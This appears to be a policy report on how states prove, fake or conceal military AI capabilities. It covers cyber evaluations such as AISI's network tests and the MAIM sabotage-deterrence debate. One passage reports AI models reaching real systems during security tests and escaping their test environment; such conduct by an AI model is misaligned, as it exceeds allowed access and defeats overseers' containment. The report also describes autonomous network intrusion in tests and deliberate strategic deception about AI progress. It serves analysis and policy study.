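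The analysts also knew what to look for, because the new launch sites resembled installations they had already photographed at the Soviet test ranges. Penkovsky's reports gave them an independent reason to believe the photographs that showed no launch sites were accurate. Today's claims of an AI gap are harder to check this way, because satellite photographs cannot show how capable a model is.

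## Proving or faking an AI capability

Khrushchev could claim missiles he didn't have, but he couldn't have faked Sputnik, because anyone with a radio could hear it. AI gives outsiders less to observe, as Missy Cummings, then an engineering professor at Duke University, argued in *The AI that Wasn't There*, a 2020 essay in Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues' *Policy Roundtable*. A warship visiting a foreign port is concrete evidence of naval progress, Cummings wrote, but people watching an AI demonstration can't be sure whether software or a hidden team of humans is producing the results. A country can therefore fake advanced AI fairly easily, and it may benefit because rivals could spend a great deal trying to match or counter something that doesn't exist. Cummings concluded that the perception of AI prowess "may be just as important" as actually having it.

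Cummings wrote before the current generation of models, and some of the essay's judgments are out of date. For example, Cummings questioned the reputation of DeepMind, Google's AI lab, because it had earned little revenue and its best-known successes were in games. Four years later, two of its researchers shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A rival that had dismissed DeepMind as hype would have made a serious mistake. The essay's examples of faking also come from business, and none involves a government faking military AI.

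The point about verification doesn't depend on those judgments, and better AI may have strengthened it. In 2020, an AI system that appeared to break into a company's network unaided would have looked fake. Real systems can now do this in tests, so a faked demonstration no longer stands out.

In 2022, *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, applied Cummings's argument to warnings in Washington about an "AI gap" with China, which it compared to the missile gap. Its evidence against an AI gap was that the United States and its allies dominated the supply of advanced chips, influential research and AI talent. Outsiders can measure all three, but these measurements show who could build advanced AI, not who has built it.

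### How faking works

The easiest fake is an announcement without evidence. It costs nothing, and secrecy gives the government a ready excuse for refusing to show proof.

A staged demonstration is more convincing. Suppose a defense ministry invites foreign attachés to watch its AI break into a computer network. The ministry can choose a network whose flaws its engineers already know, then train the AI on that network until it has more or less memorized the route. The AI really does what the audience sees, but it might fail on any other network. Similarly, the US Army made its 1984 missile defense test easier by heating the target.

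Cummings called using hidden human help to fake an AI capability the "Wizard of Oz" method. At some companies, people have pretended to be calendar-scheduling chatbots, and call center workers have typed transcripts that customers thought came from software. A government can do the same with hackers it already employs, and can classify the place where they work. The method fails when a task demands more speed or volume than people can supply. Ten experts can impersonate an AI that breaks into one network in a day, but not an AI that breaks into 500 in an hour.

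A government can also publish only its successes. If an AI breaks into a network in one attempt out of 20, a ministry that films 60 attempts has a 95% chance of recording at least one success. The film would be genuine, but viewers would badly overrate the AI unless they knew how many attempts had failed.

Even honest test results can be reported selectively. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports tests of an OpenAI model on real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the challenges Irregular classed as easy, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. A press office could truthfully quote either the 63% or the zero. In another set of tests, the model solved 20 of 22 tasks "at least once", a measure that counts a task as solved even if most attempts at it failed.

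All four methods depend on the state controlling what outsiders see. They become much harder to use if someone else chooses the task, counts every attempt and makes sure no people are helping the AI.

### Why AI is hard to brandish

States often deter rivals by displaying a weapon as a warning. Lonergan argues that this is especially difficult with AI because it is opaque even to its own engineers and governments have incentives to keep it secret. Even models described as "open" usually come without complete information about their training. So a government that wanted to explain its AI to a rival could not do so completely, and it would have military reasons to withhold much of what it could explain.

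AI also makes many other things work better, rather than being a weapon in itself. Lonergan follows the political scientist Michael Horowitz in comparing it to electricity. A drone flown by an AI looks much like one flown by a human. Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, whom Lonergan cites, expect AI to help armed forces most with organization, planning and logistics. If they are right, a rival might not notice the most valuable military AI even if its owner didn't try to hide it.

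Showing off an AI weapon can also frighten a rival without deterring it. A threat to retaliate is more believable if a machine will carry it out automatically. But to be deterred, the rival must also believe that it will be safe if it holds back. Lonergan points out that the rival may doubt this if nobody can call the machine off, or if the machine acts too fast for anyone to stop it.

*Decoding Intentions*, a study by the Georgetown University research center CSET, looks at how states and companies can send credible signals about AI despite these problems. It describes four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the sender incurs the cost.

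| Signal | When the sender pays | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | If it breaks a public promise | A public commitment to test models |
| **Sunk costs** | At the start | A large investment in testing facilities |
| **Installment costs** | Over the following years | Continuing to account for the AI chips in data centers |
| **Reducible costs** | At the start, though it may recover some of the cost later | Investment in models whose workings are easier to interpret |

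These signals mainly reveal intentions. A government that builds an expensive testing center shows that it takes testing seriously, not that its AI works. Spending on AI in general doesn't show that the AI works either, because a government can spend a fortune on a program that fails. Cummings warned that people tend to judge who has the best AI by who spends the most on it.

CSET also considers signals from private companies, which lead much of AI development and may have different interests from their home governments. When officials and company leaders send compatible messages, other states have more reason to believe both. But some signals are unintentional, and officials may misread them if they don't know enough about the technology. For example, a company might publish an impressive result to attract customers, and a foreign intelligence service might take it as a warning from the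 company's government. CSET recommends including signals in war games and in talks with allies and competitors, so that each side learns what the other's signals mean.

### What each kind of proof gives away

A state has four main ways to prove to rivals what its AI can do, and each reveals some information.

| Proof | Why outsiders can trust it | What the owner gives away |
|---|---|---|
| **Public release** | Anyone can try the model on a task of their choice | Rivals can use it, and defenders can prepare for it |
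| **Test by an outside body** | The owner doesn't choose the task or count the results | The tester gets access, and published results warn defenders |
| **Solved problem with a checkable answer** | Anyone can check the answer | The answer, and the news that AI can find it |
| **Live operation** | It works against a real opponent | Often the method, and the owner may face retaliation |

Capabilities are hard to fake in a publicly released model because users keep giving it new tasks. The developer can protect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) by running the model on its own computers and letting people use it over the internet. Rivals can still use the model for their own work and study its answers. A developer can limit what rivals gain by releasing a weaker version, as Anthropic did with Fable, but then the release proves only what the weaker version can do.

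A live operation proves that the attack worked, but the victim may not know that an AI carried it out. Someone who finds an intruder in a network sees commands that a person could have typed. The AI's owner would have to claim the attack to get credit for the AI, and the claim about the AI's role could still be false. The speed and number of the attacks may be the best evidence that an AI was involved.

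Real attacks have so far been less impressive than the tests. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC said that attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper to run, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Some demonstrations were unplanned. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and other credentials. These incidents proved that the models could leave a test environment, but not that they could defeat a well-defended target.

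### OpenAI's mathematical proofs

Mathematics allows an unusually clear demonstration of an AI capability. According to Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer could check.

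Programs such as Lean check these proofs. The author writes the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A skeptic in Beijing can run the checker, confirm that the formal theorem matches the original problem, and make sure that the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions, all without trusting OpenAI or even following the argument. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, the kind of mistake a checker catches.

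Most ways to fake an AI capability could not have produced OpenAI's progress on 372 open problems. The company could not have rehearsed answers to problems that nobody had solved. A proof doesn't show who found it, so hidden human help remains possible in principle. But OpenAI would have had to secretly employ enough mathematicians to make progress on 372 problems at once, which would be almost as remarkable as the AI.

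Publishing only the successes matters less with mathematical proofs than with a filmed demonstration, because a proof is valid however many other attempts failed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model made progress on about 9% of them. That rate would be poor for a weapon, because each failed attack can alert the enemy, but OpenAI can discard failed proofs without harm.

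The proofs establish a minimum for what OpenAI's AI can do, but not a maximum. The model might have solved more problems with more attempts or computing power, and OpenAI may have had a stronger model that it didn't use. A weak model can't produce a valid proof of a theorem that mathematicians have failed to prove for years, so checkable answers can expose exaggeration. They can't expose feigned weakness, since a strong model can easily produce nothing. Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra solved no elite challenges is better evidence of a limit because an outside tester was trying to get the best from the model, but it applies only to that model with the time and tools it had.

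Proofs of hard theorems also establish a model's minimum ability only in mathematics. The model probably reasons well about other things, but the proofs don't show that it can guide a drone or find a submarine.

OpenAI revealed relatively little. Readers learned the proofs and that an AI could find them, but not how the company had trained the model. The United States had similarly shown what its stealth aircraft could do without revealing how they did it.

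A government with a stock of software flaws can't prove its capability by publishing the flaws, because software makers would soon repair them. It could instead publish a digital fingerprint of each flaw, a short string of characters that a standard mathematical function produces from a written description. In practice nobody can recover the description from the string or write a different description that produces the same string. After the software's maker has repaired a flaw, the government can publish the description and prove that it knew about the flaw when it published the fingerprint. By then that flaw is useless, but the proof makes the government's other fingerprints more believable.

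### The British test of simulated company networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can break into them. In April 2026, according to AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. On 1 December, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest network in every completed run, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

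Specialists had reviewed the design of this network, called Zero Energy, and AISI had not deliberately left a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. This is strong evidence about this particular network, because a model that succeeded less than 78% of the time would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

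The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI also switched off the safeguards that stop public users from asking the model to attack networks. This matters much more for judging the risk from ordinary users than the risk from a government, which could build its own model or arrange access to one without safeguards.

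A military operation also requires much more than moving through a network. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI has a 50% chance of getting into a network, a 95% chance of taking control of it once inside, a 50% chance of avoiding the defenders, and a 60% chance of causing damage that the enemy can't repair before it affects the fighting. If these chances are independent, the whole operation succeeds only about 14% of the time. An AI can therefore get a near-perfect result on a test that starts inside the network and still be a poor weapon.

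The people using a system can also make it fail. RAND's *For Geopolitics, What AI Can't Do Will Be as Important* (2025) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship with the advanced Aegis combat system, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. RAND blames user error and a badly designed interface. A laboratory test of the ship's radar and computers would not have predicted the failure.

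Publishing the result also gave defenders a reason to prepare. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC told organizations to reassess their resilience now. Foreign governments can read the same advice. If a state had secretly built a model this capable for use in war, publishing an outside test result would have reduced the element of surprise.

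A rival may also question whether the tester is independent. AISI is independent of OpenAI, but it belongs to the government of a close American ally, and China might suspect both countries of wanting to make American AI look strong. Public access to GPT-6.2 Astra makes that suspicion harder to maintain. The public version's safeguards prevent outsiders from repeating the test exactly, but they can check whether the model's general ability makes the result plausible. A state would find it much harder to arrange a convincing test of a classified model, because it would be least willing to give access to the testers its rival would trust most.

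### The Pentagon's AI strategy and the "Super Intelligence Office"

Governments also display AI strength through strategies, speeches and names. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the US Defense Department, issued a strategy on 9 January to make the armed forces "AI-first", with the stated purpose of adopting AI faster. Pete Hegseth, the department's head, ordered officials to remove bureaucratic barriers, share data and start seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with one person in charge. Under the strategy, the forces should also get the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release.

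The strategy describes one of the projects, Project Grant, as moving deterrence from "static postures and speculation" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results", but doesn't explain how. The department published its ambitions but kept other initiatives secret in a classified annex.

FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) supports the strategy, arguing that the department has historically failed at adopting technology, not at inventing it, and that the strategy addresses real obstacles such as offices that hoard data. On this view, the publicity is incidental, or perhaps useful for pushing a slow bureaucracy. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from the US National Defense University, treats display as one function of AI leadership, which it calls both an "internal force multiplier" and an "external signaling mechanism".

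Some critics have dismissed the strategy as "AI peacocking", a show meant to impress. Abou-Elias and Hartung argue in *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* that the Pentagon uses AI both as a military tool and as a "PR instrument" for getting more public money. They also question how well the systems perform and who is accountable for them. If they are right, the display is aimed mainly at Congress and American taxpayers, and a foreign government that takes it as a measure of military strength is relying on publicity meant for a domestic audience.

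The strategy can be both a genuine plan and a display, but it is weak evidence of capability. Its deadlines resemble what CSET calls tying hands, since each project had to give its first demonstration within six months. However, progress reports go to the department's own senior officials, so the public can't see whether a project missed its deadline, and missing one does little damage abroad. A rival can learn more from the 30-day target, which suggests that American forces expect to use roughly the same general-purpose models that companies have just released. The rival can often try those models too.

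Hegseth also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what its users intend. A rival could read this as determination, or as a sign that the United States is willing to field unreliable systems.

On 29 September President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official communications. In November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. In the announcement, which appears in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the office's head, Cameron Stanley, called the change "a clear signal of where the Department of War is going" and spoke of using "sovereign Super Intelligence" to ensure military superiority.

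The Pentagon has renamed its chief AI office the "Super Intelligence Office", although researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the renaming order defines the new term to cover the same technologies as the old one, and that the office's programs continue as before. Terrill's *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026) reports that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. Since the government published the definition, it has not exactly lied about its capabilities. But the name is not evidence of advanced AI, because a government with mediocre AI could adopt it just as easily.

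The office also became less open after the change. Vincent (2026) found in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's website now named only two leaders, and that spokespersons would not confirm who ran Maven, the Pentagon's main AI system for command and intelligence. A former military official told Vincent that without transparency, the military was at real risk of misusing AI.

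Because of the new vocabulary, a foreign analyst who finds "super intelligence" in an American document can no longer tell from the term alone whether it refers to a chatbot or a historic breakthrough. If the United States ever built superintelligence and wanted to announce it, it would need to describe it differently.

### Which claims to believe without proof

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has a certain AI capability. If the rival would claim the capability whether or not it had it, the claim should leave the estimate at 20%. But if the rival passes a test that a state with the capability would pass 90% of the time and a state without it only 1% of the time, the estimate should rise to 96%.

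Without proof, a government should believe only what it already had good reason to believe, and public models provide much of that reason. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026.

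A government can therefore believe almost any technically competent state that claims to have hacking AI as good as the best public models of seven months ago. The state could have downloaded something similar, so it gains little by lying. By this reasoning, many states should be able to claim credibly that they match GPT-6 Astra's performance on Zero Energy from around the middle of 2027. That date is uncertain because the AI Security Institute cautioned against treating its figures as a prediction of whether open-weight models would reproduce the more recent jumps in ability.

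An American claim to have a model a few months ahead of the public ones is also believable, because OpenAI's proofs came from an unreleased model and the government has arranged early access to new models. The same claim from a state with no leading AI company deserves much more doubt. Such a state might have stolen a model or made its own discovery, but it should be able to prove its capability by solving a hard problem with a checkable answer, which would reveal little about its secrets.

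Any state, including the United States, needs to offer proof when it claims that its AI can achieve a particular military effect. Public models can show that AI is good at finding software flaws, but not that a government has used it to get into a particular air defense network, or that the attack would work on the day of a war. Claims of weakness are even harder to prove, because no demonstration can show that a state isn't hiding something better. Testing those claims requires the kinds of checks that an international agreement might provide.

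## When showing an AI lead invites sabotage or attack

A government that proves it is ahead in AI may make itself less safe. Most of the lead's military value may lie several years ahead, and a rival that expects to be much weaker by then has a reason to attack now. A finished nuclear arsenal deters attack because enough of it would survive to hit back, but an AI lead offers no such protection while it is still growing.

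Showing an AI lead can invite attack because of the commitment problem that Fearon described. Suppose A leads in AI, B is its rival, and they are dividing something worth 1. A war would do 0.1 worth of damage to each side. B has a 50% chance of winning a war today, but A's AI will cut that to 20% within three years. Fighting is therefore worth 0.4 to B now but only 0.1 in three years, when A could force B to accept a share of about 0.1. A would rather promise B 0.4 forever than fight today, but once A is stronger it has no reason to keep the promise. Both sides know all the numbers, so A can't prevent this war by being honest about its strength. If B did not know that A's AI was improving, it would see no reason to hurry.

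Leaders have considered preventive attacks before. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened. The United States did bomb Iran's nuclear program in 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

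### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) argue that the threat of sabotage already restrains the leading AI powers. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that a state will try to reach superintelligence through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Even if this only made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year. The leading state might lose control of the result, which would endanger everyone. If it kept control, it could dominate its rivals. The paper argues that the rivals, who lose in both cases, would sabotage the project before it finished.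 A leader that expects this has little reason to start, so the threat slows the race without a treaty.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| **Espionage** | Reading the messages of an AI company's staff |
| **Covert sabotage** | Corrupting training data, or making chips fail more often |
| **Open cyberattack** | Disabling a data center's cooling or a nearby power plant |
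| **Physical attack** | Striking the data center with missiles |
| **Wider hostilities** | Attacking many data centers, or threatening things unrelated to AI |

Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, so a developer might not realize that someone had sabotaged one. Data centers are also hard to protect. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Even then, hackers and disloyal employees could reach it.

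MAIM therefore makes it dangerous to show a large lead, but it also gives some states a reason to be more open. If China might attack any American data center that it suspects of building superintelligence, the United States benefits from showing which ones only run consumer chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centers, because even a rumor of fortification could alarm a rival. These arrangements would benefit a state with a harmless project but give a state secretly trying to build superintelligence a stronger reason to conceal it.

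### Where concealment becomes better

A simple model shows how a leader might balance deterrence against the risk of attack. The model and its numbers were invented for this report and are not part of the MAIM proposal.

Let *x* be how far ahead B thinks A is, from 0 (no better than public models) to 1 (on the verge of superintelligence). Looking strong is worth 6*x* to A because B gives way in more disputes. B attacks with probability *x*², which is small for a modest lead but rises steeply as B becomes alarmed. An attack costs A 10. On average, A gains

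*V* = 6*x* − 10*x*².

| Lead that B perceives | Deterrent benefit | Expected loss from attack | Net gain to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **0.1** | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **0.3** | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **0.5** | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| **0.6** | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 |
| **0.8** | 4.8 | 6.4 | −1.6 |
| **1** | 6.0 | 10.0 | −4.0 |

If A has to show everything or nothing, it should reveal a lead below 0.6 and conceal a larger one. If it can disclose selectively, it does best by appearing to have a lead of 0.3. It would feign weakness by showing only some of its results if its lead were 0.8, and exaggerate if its lead were only 0.1. But if every state tries to appear to have a lead of 0.3, B learns little from seeing that lead and may start to assume the worst.

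If rivals overestimate a state's lead, the state should try to correct them. Suppose B believes A's lead is 0.7 when it is 0.4. A's payoff is −0.7 if it stays silent and 0.8 if it proves the truth. But A can't fully prove that its lead is that small, as with any claim of weakness. If A must also deter a weaker neighbor, it faces the further problem in Hummel's model, because reassuring B might embolden the neighbor.

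A's best choice also depends on how much damage an attack would do. If backup copies of its models and spare data centers halved the loss to 5, A would do best by appearing to be at 0.6, and showing even the largest lead would be better than showing nothing. If B can no longer do useful damage once A's AI is finished, revealing the finished capability is worth the full 6, so A has a strong reason to stay quiet while its AI is vulnerable and announce it afterward. B can work this out too, so it may find A's silence alarming.

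### Why a leader would understate its progress

MAIM depends on each side knowing roughly how close the other is to superintelligence. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that neither side will know this reliably. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centers, but the surprise over DeepSeek suggested that new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter as much. Progress is also hard to track because it may come in sudden jumps and is spread across many laboratories and sites.

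A government could see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and attack needlessly. It could also miss a real breakthrough and act too late. Arnold worries that missing a breakthrough looks so much worse than attacking needlessly that governments will attack on weak evidence. Each side might then attack because it expects the other to attack first.

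A state that leads in AI has good reason to mislead rivals about its progress. Arnold expects states to support their secrecy with disinformation that understates their progress, and calls this rational because it helps them avoid sabotage and win the race. Advanced AI could help design the disinformation. But a rival that discovered the deception would be suspicious of every later sign of slow progress.

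Delaney makes a similar point in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). If the US government thinks that China would probably attack and that the United States would then back down, its best strategy may be not to race "visibly". It could do this by slowing down or by hiding its work, and the two might look much the same from outside.

There is no direct evidence yet that a state has understated its AI progress to avoid sabotage. Companies have strong reasons to advertise their progress to customers and investors, so a leading American company would find it hard to appear much less advanced than it was. It could more easily hide one research method, or how much of its research AI was doing without human help.

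### Would rivals attack, and would the leader back down?

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks MAIM into three claims and gives a rough personal probability for each. Delaney uses China as the state that might attack and the United States as the leader.

| Claim | Delaney's probability | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | About 70% | Nuclear weapons might still protect it |
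| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% | China may fear a war, or expect to catch up |
| If so, the United States backs down | About 60% | It may think China is bluffing, or move its work underground |

Multiplying these gives about 25%. Raising each probability to 80% would double the result to 51%. Delaney notes that the claims affect each other, because China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response. The same arithmetic gives a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down, which could mean war between nuclear powers.

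In Delaney's breakdown, proof that American AI is far ahead makes the first claim more likely to be true, but proof that the United States could and would retaliate for an attack on its data centers makes the second less likely. A leading state might therefore show its ability to punish sabotage while hiding the progress that would provoke it.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argue that a state which stops its program bears "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", because it loses the program either way. Suppose success would be worth 10 and rivals have a 90% chance of stopping the project. Stopping is worth 0, while continuing is worth 1 on average, before counting the cost of the work. If secrecy cut the rivals' chance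 of stopping the project to 50%, continuing would be worth 5. In this example, the threat makes secrecy much more valuable but doesn't make stopping worthwhile.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a state determined to race would still have to spend heavily on protection. In the example, spending 2 on protection would turn the average gain of 1 into a loss of 1. Fortifying the project would also reveal the state's intentions and justify a stronger response. This reply is strongest for a project that rivals can see. If secrecy makes continuing worth 5, having to spend 2 would not be enough to make the state stop.

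Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the RAND objection that bad intelligence could trigger a premature attack, and to Arnold's similar warning. They argue that these dangers come from racing to build superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They think rivals will consider sabotage anyway, and that clear warnings and inspections would make them less likely to start it by mistake. This is a fair defense of the inspections but a weaker one of making the threat more explicit, since a leader that takes the threat seriously has more reason to hide.

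Other critics focus on time and the comparison with nuclear weapons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies a key assumption, that outsiders can detect dangerous progress and stop it before anyone builds smarter-than-human AI. Hendrycks and Khoja report David Abecassis's objection that a recursion could take only days or weeks. They answer that most projections allow months or years, and that states could agree on earlier warning points. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM lacks features that make nuclear deterrence work, such as reliable retaliation and certainty about who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM relies on stopping a project, not punishing an attack, so the saboteur doesn't need to be identifiable.

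Delaney also points out that a leader could expand its computing power in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think a vague threat can still deter. Their example is the American power grid, which no rival has shut down by cyberattack even though nobody knows exactly what the response would be. This is weak evidence, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone.

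Two of the RAND authors have since proposed alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasizes resilience. Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which requires AI projects to stay vulnerable. In the model above, resilience reduces A's loss from an attack and makes a visible lead safer. But a rival that hoped to stop A might attack earlier if it saw A becoming harder to damage.

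### Showing restraint instead of hiding strength

A leader could instead try to convince its rival that it will not abuse its power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this if it expected to gain a decisive advantage from AI. The paper's worst case is "trampling", in which the leader uses that advantage to threaten another country's survival.

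In their model, A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A sends a signal, and B then decides whether to start a preventive war. If B waits, A gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a preventive war would lower each side's payoff by 10. Exploitation would lower B's payoff by 100 and raise an aggressive A's by 50, but a restrained A would gain nothing from it.

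The four kinds of costly signal that CSET described then have very different effects.

| Signal | When A pays | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | Only if it exploits its advantage | Prevents exploitation if the penalty is at least 50 |
| **Sunk costs** | At the start, whatever it does later | Does not show whether A is restrained |
| **Installment costs** | Later, whatever it does | Does not show whether A is restrained |
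| **Reducible costs** | At the start, but it recovers the money by holding back | Prevents exploitation if the deposit is at least 50 |

Sunk costs fail as a signal of restraint because an aggressive A gains more from avoiding an early war. A restrained A would accept a loss of up to 10 to avoid one. An aggressive A would accept a loss of up to 60, because it would avoid the war and then gain 50 from exploitation. An aggressive A will therefore bear any cost that a restrained A would. Installment costs fail for the same reason. This reverses the usual case, in which the more determined government is the one willing to bear the cost.

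A large enough penalty or deposit works even if B never finds out which type A is, because both types then prefer to hold back. A signal can reveal A's type only under narrower conditions. The penalty for exploitation must be at least 60, and an aggressive A must also expect to lose at least 10 by leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because B would catch up. It would then prefer an early war to making the commitment, so its refusal would reveal its type.

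Patell and Guest identify two problems with making such commitments in practice. The first is that AI could shift power toward the country making the commitment. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other countries might be too weak to do so. A deposit that looks huge today might be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer.

The second problem is that governments change. If there is a chance *p* that a restrained A will become aggressive and exploit its advantage, B expects to lose 100*p* by waiting and 10 by fighting, so B waits only if *p* is at most 10%. Patell and Guest treat this as a threat to commitments that rely on tied hands. In their model, however, a penalty of 50 or more would still restrain the new government, unless it wanted dominance more than the aggressive type in the original example did.

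They suggest several measures that the United States could combine. It could give Congress more control over first strikes, or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI models should behave. More speculatively, it could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them over the internet. If the United States broke its promise, that country could seize or destroy the chips. An aggressive United States might try to recapture them first, but it would then have to attack two targets at once.

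Some of these signals would reveal secrets. The Pentagon could tell more members of Congress about AI weapons in its special access programs, but Patell and Guest warn that changing the rules for those programs might suggest that such weapons were coming. A rival would also want assurance that no other powerful AI systems were hidden from it, which might require intrusive tracking of American computing power. A leading state therefore can't easily both keep its lead secret and reassure a rival about it.

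Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is uncertain, which they consider realistic. Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that A would get it first, and a 30% chance that A would then exploit it. The combined chance is 7.5%, below the 10% at which B would fight. If A proves that it has a large lead and B raises the chance that A would get the advantage first to 90%, the combined chance becomes 13.5% and B attacks. If A also reassures B enough to lower the chance of exploitation to 20%, the combined chance falls to 9% and B waits. In this example, A can safely reveal its lead only if it also shows restraint.

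Hendrycks and Khoja are much more pessimistic about such assurances. They say Russia, for example, would not trust an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Patell and Guest respond that this view overlooks the possibility of building trust deliberately. No state has tested either view with advanced AI.

### An AI lead and nuclear retaliation

A nuclear-armed rival has less reason to fear an AI lead if its nuclear forces would survive a first strike and could retaliate. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large AI lead could eventually make these second-strike forces vulnerable.

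To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to stop the defender from launching on warning, destroy all its silos, find its submarines and mobile launchers, and intercept any missiles that survived. Pimpale thinks the expense of doing all this at once has protected nuclear deterrence more than any physical limit has. By the mid-2030s, AI might do much of the engineering and paperwork that make military equipment expensive. The country leading in AI could then afford large fleets of radar and laser satellites to look for submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space.

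Pimpale illustrates the change with missile defense. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender can't keep up. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, building interceptors would make sense. But that is a hundredfold cut, and Pimpale forecasts that costs could fall tenfold. At that rate, an interceptor would cost as much as a missile. A richer leader might still win that contest, but its advantage would be much smaller.

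In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) doubts that better surveillance will be enough. A mobile launcher can move between the moment a satellite sees it and the moment a missile arrives. Underwater drones have limited power and can't communicate easily, and following submarines across an ocean would take an enormous number of sensors. The attacker also needs nearly perfect results. Even with an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, there would be a 63% chance that at least one survived.

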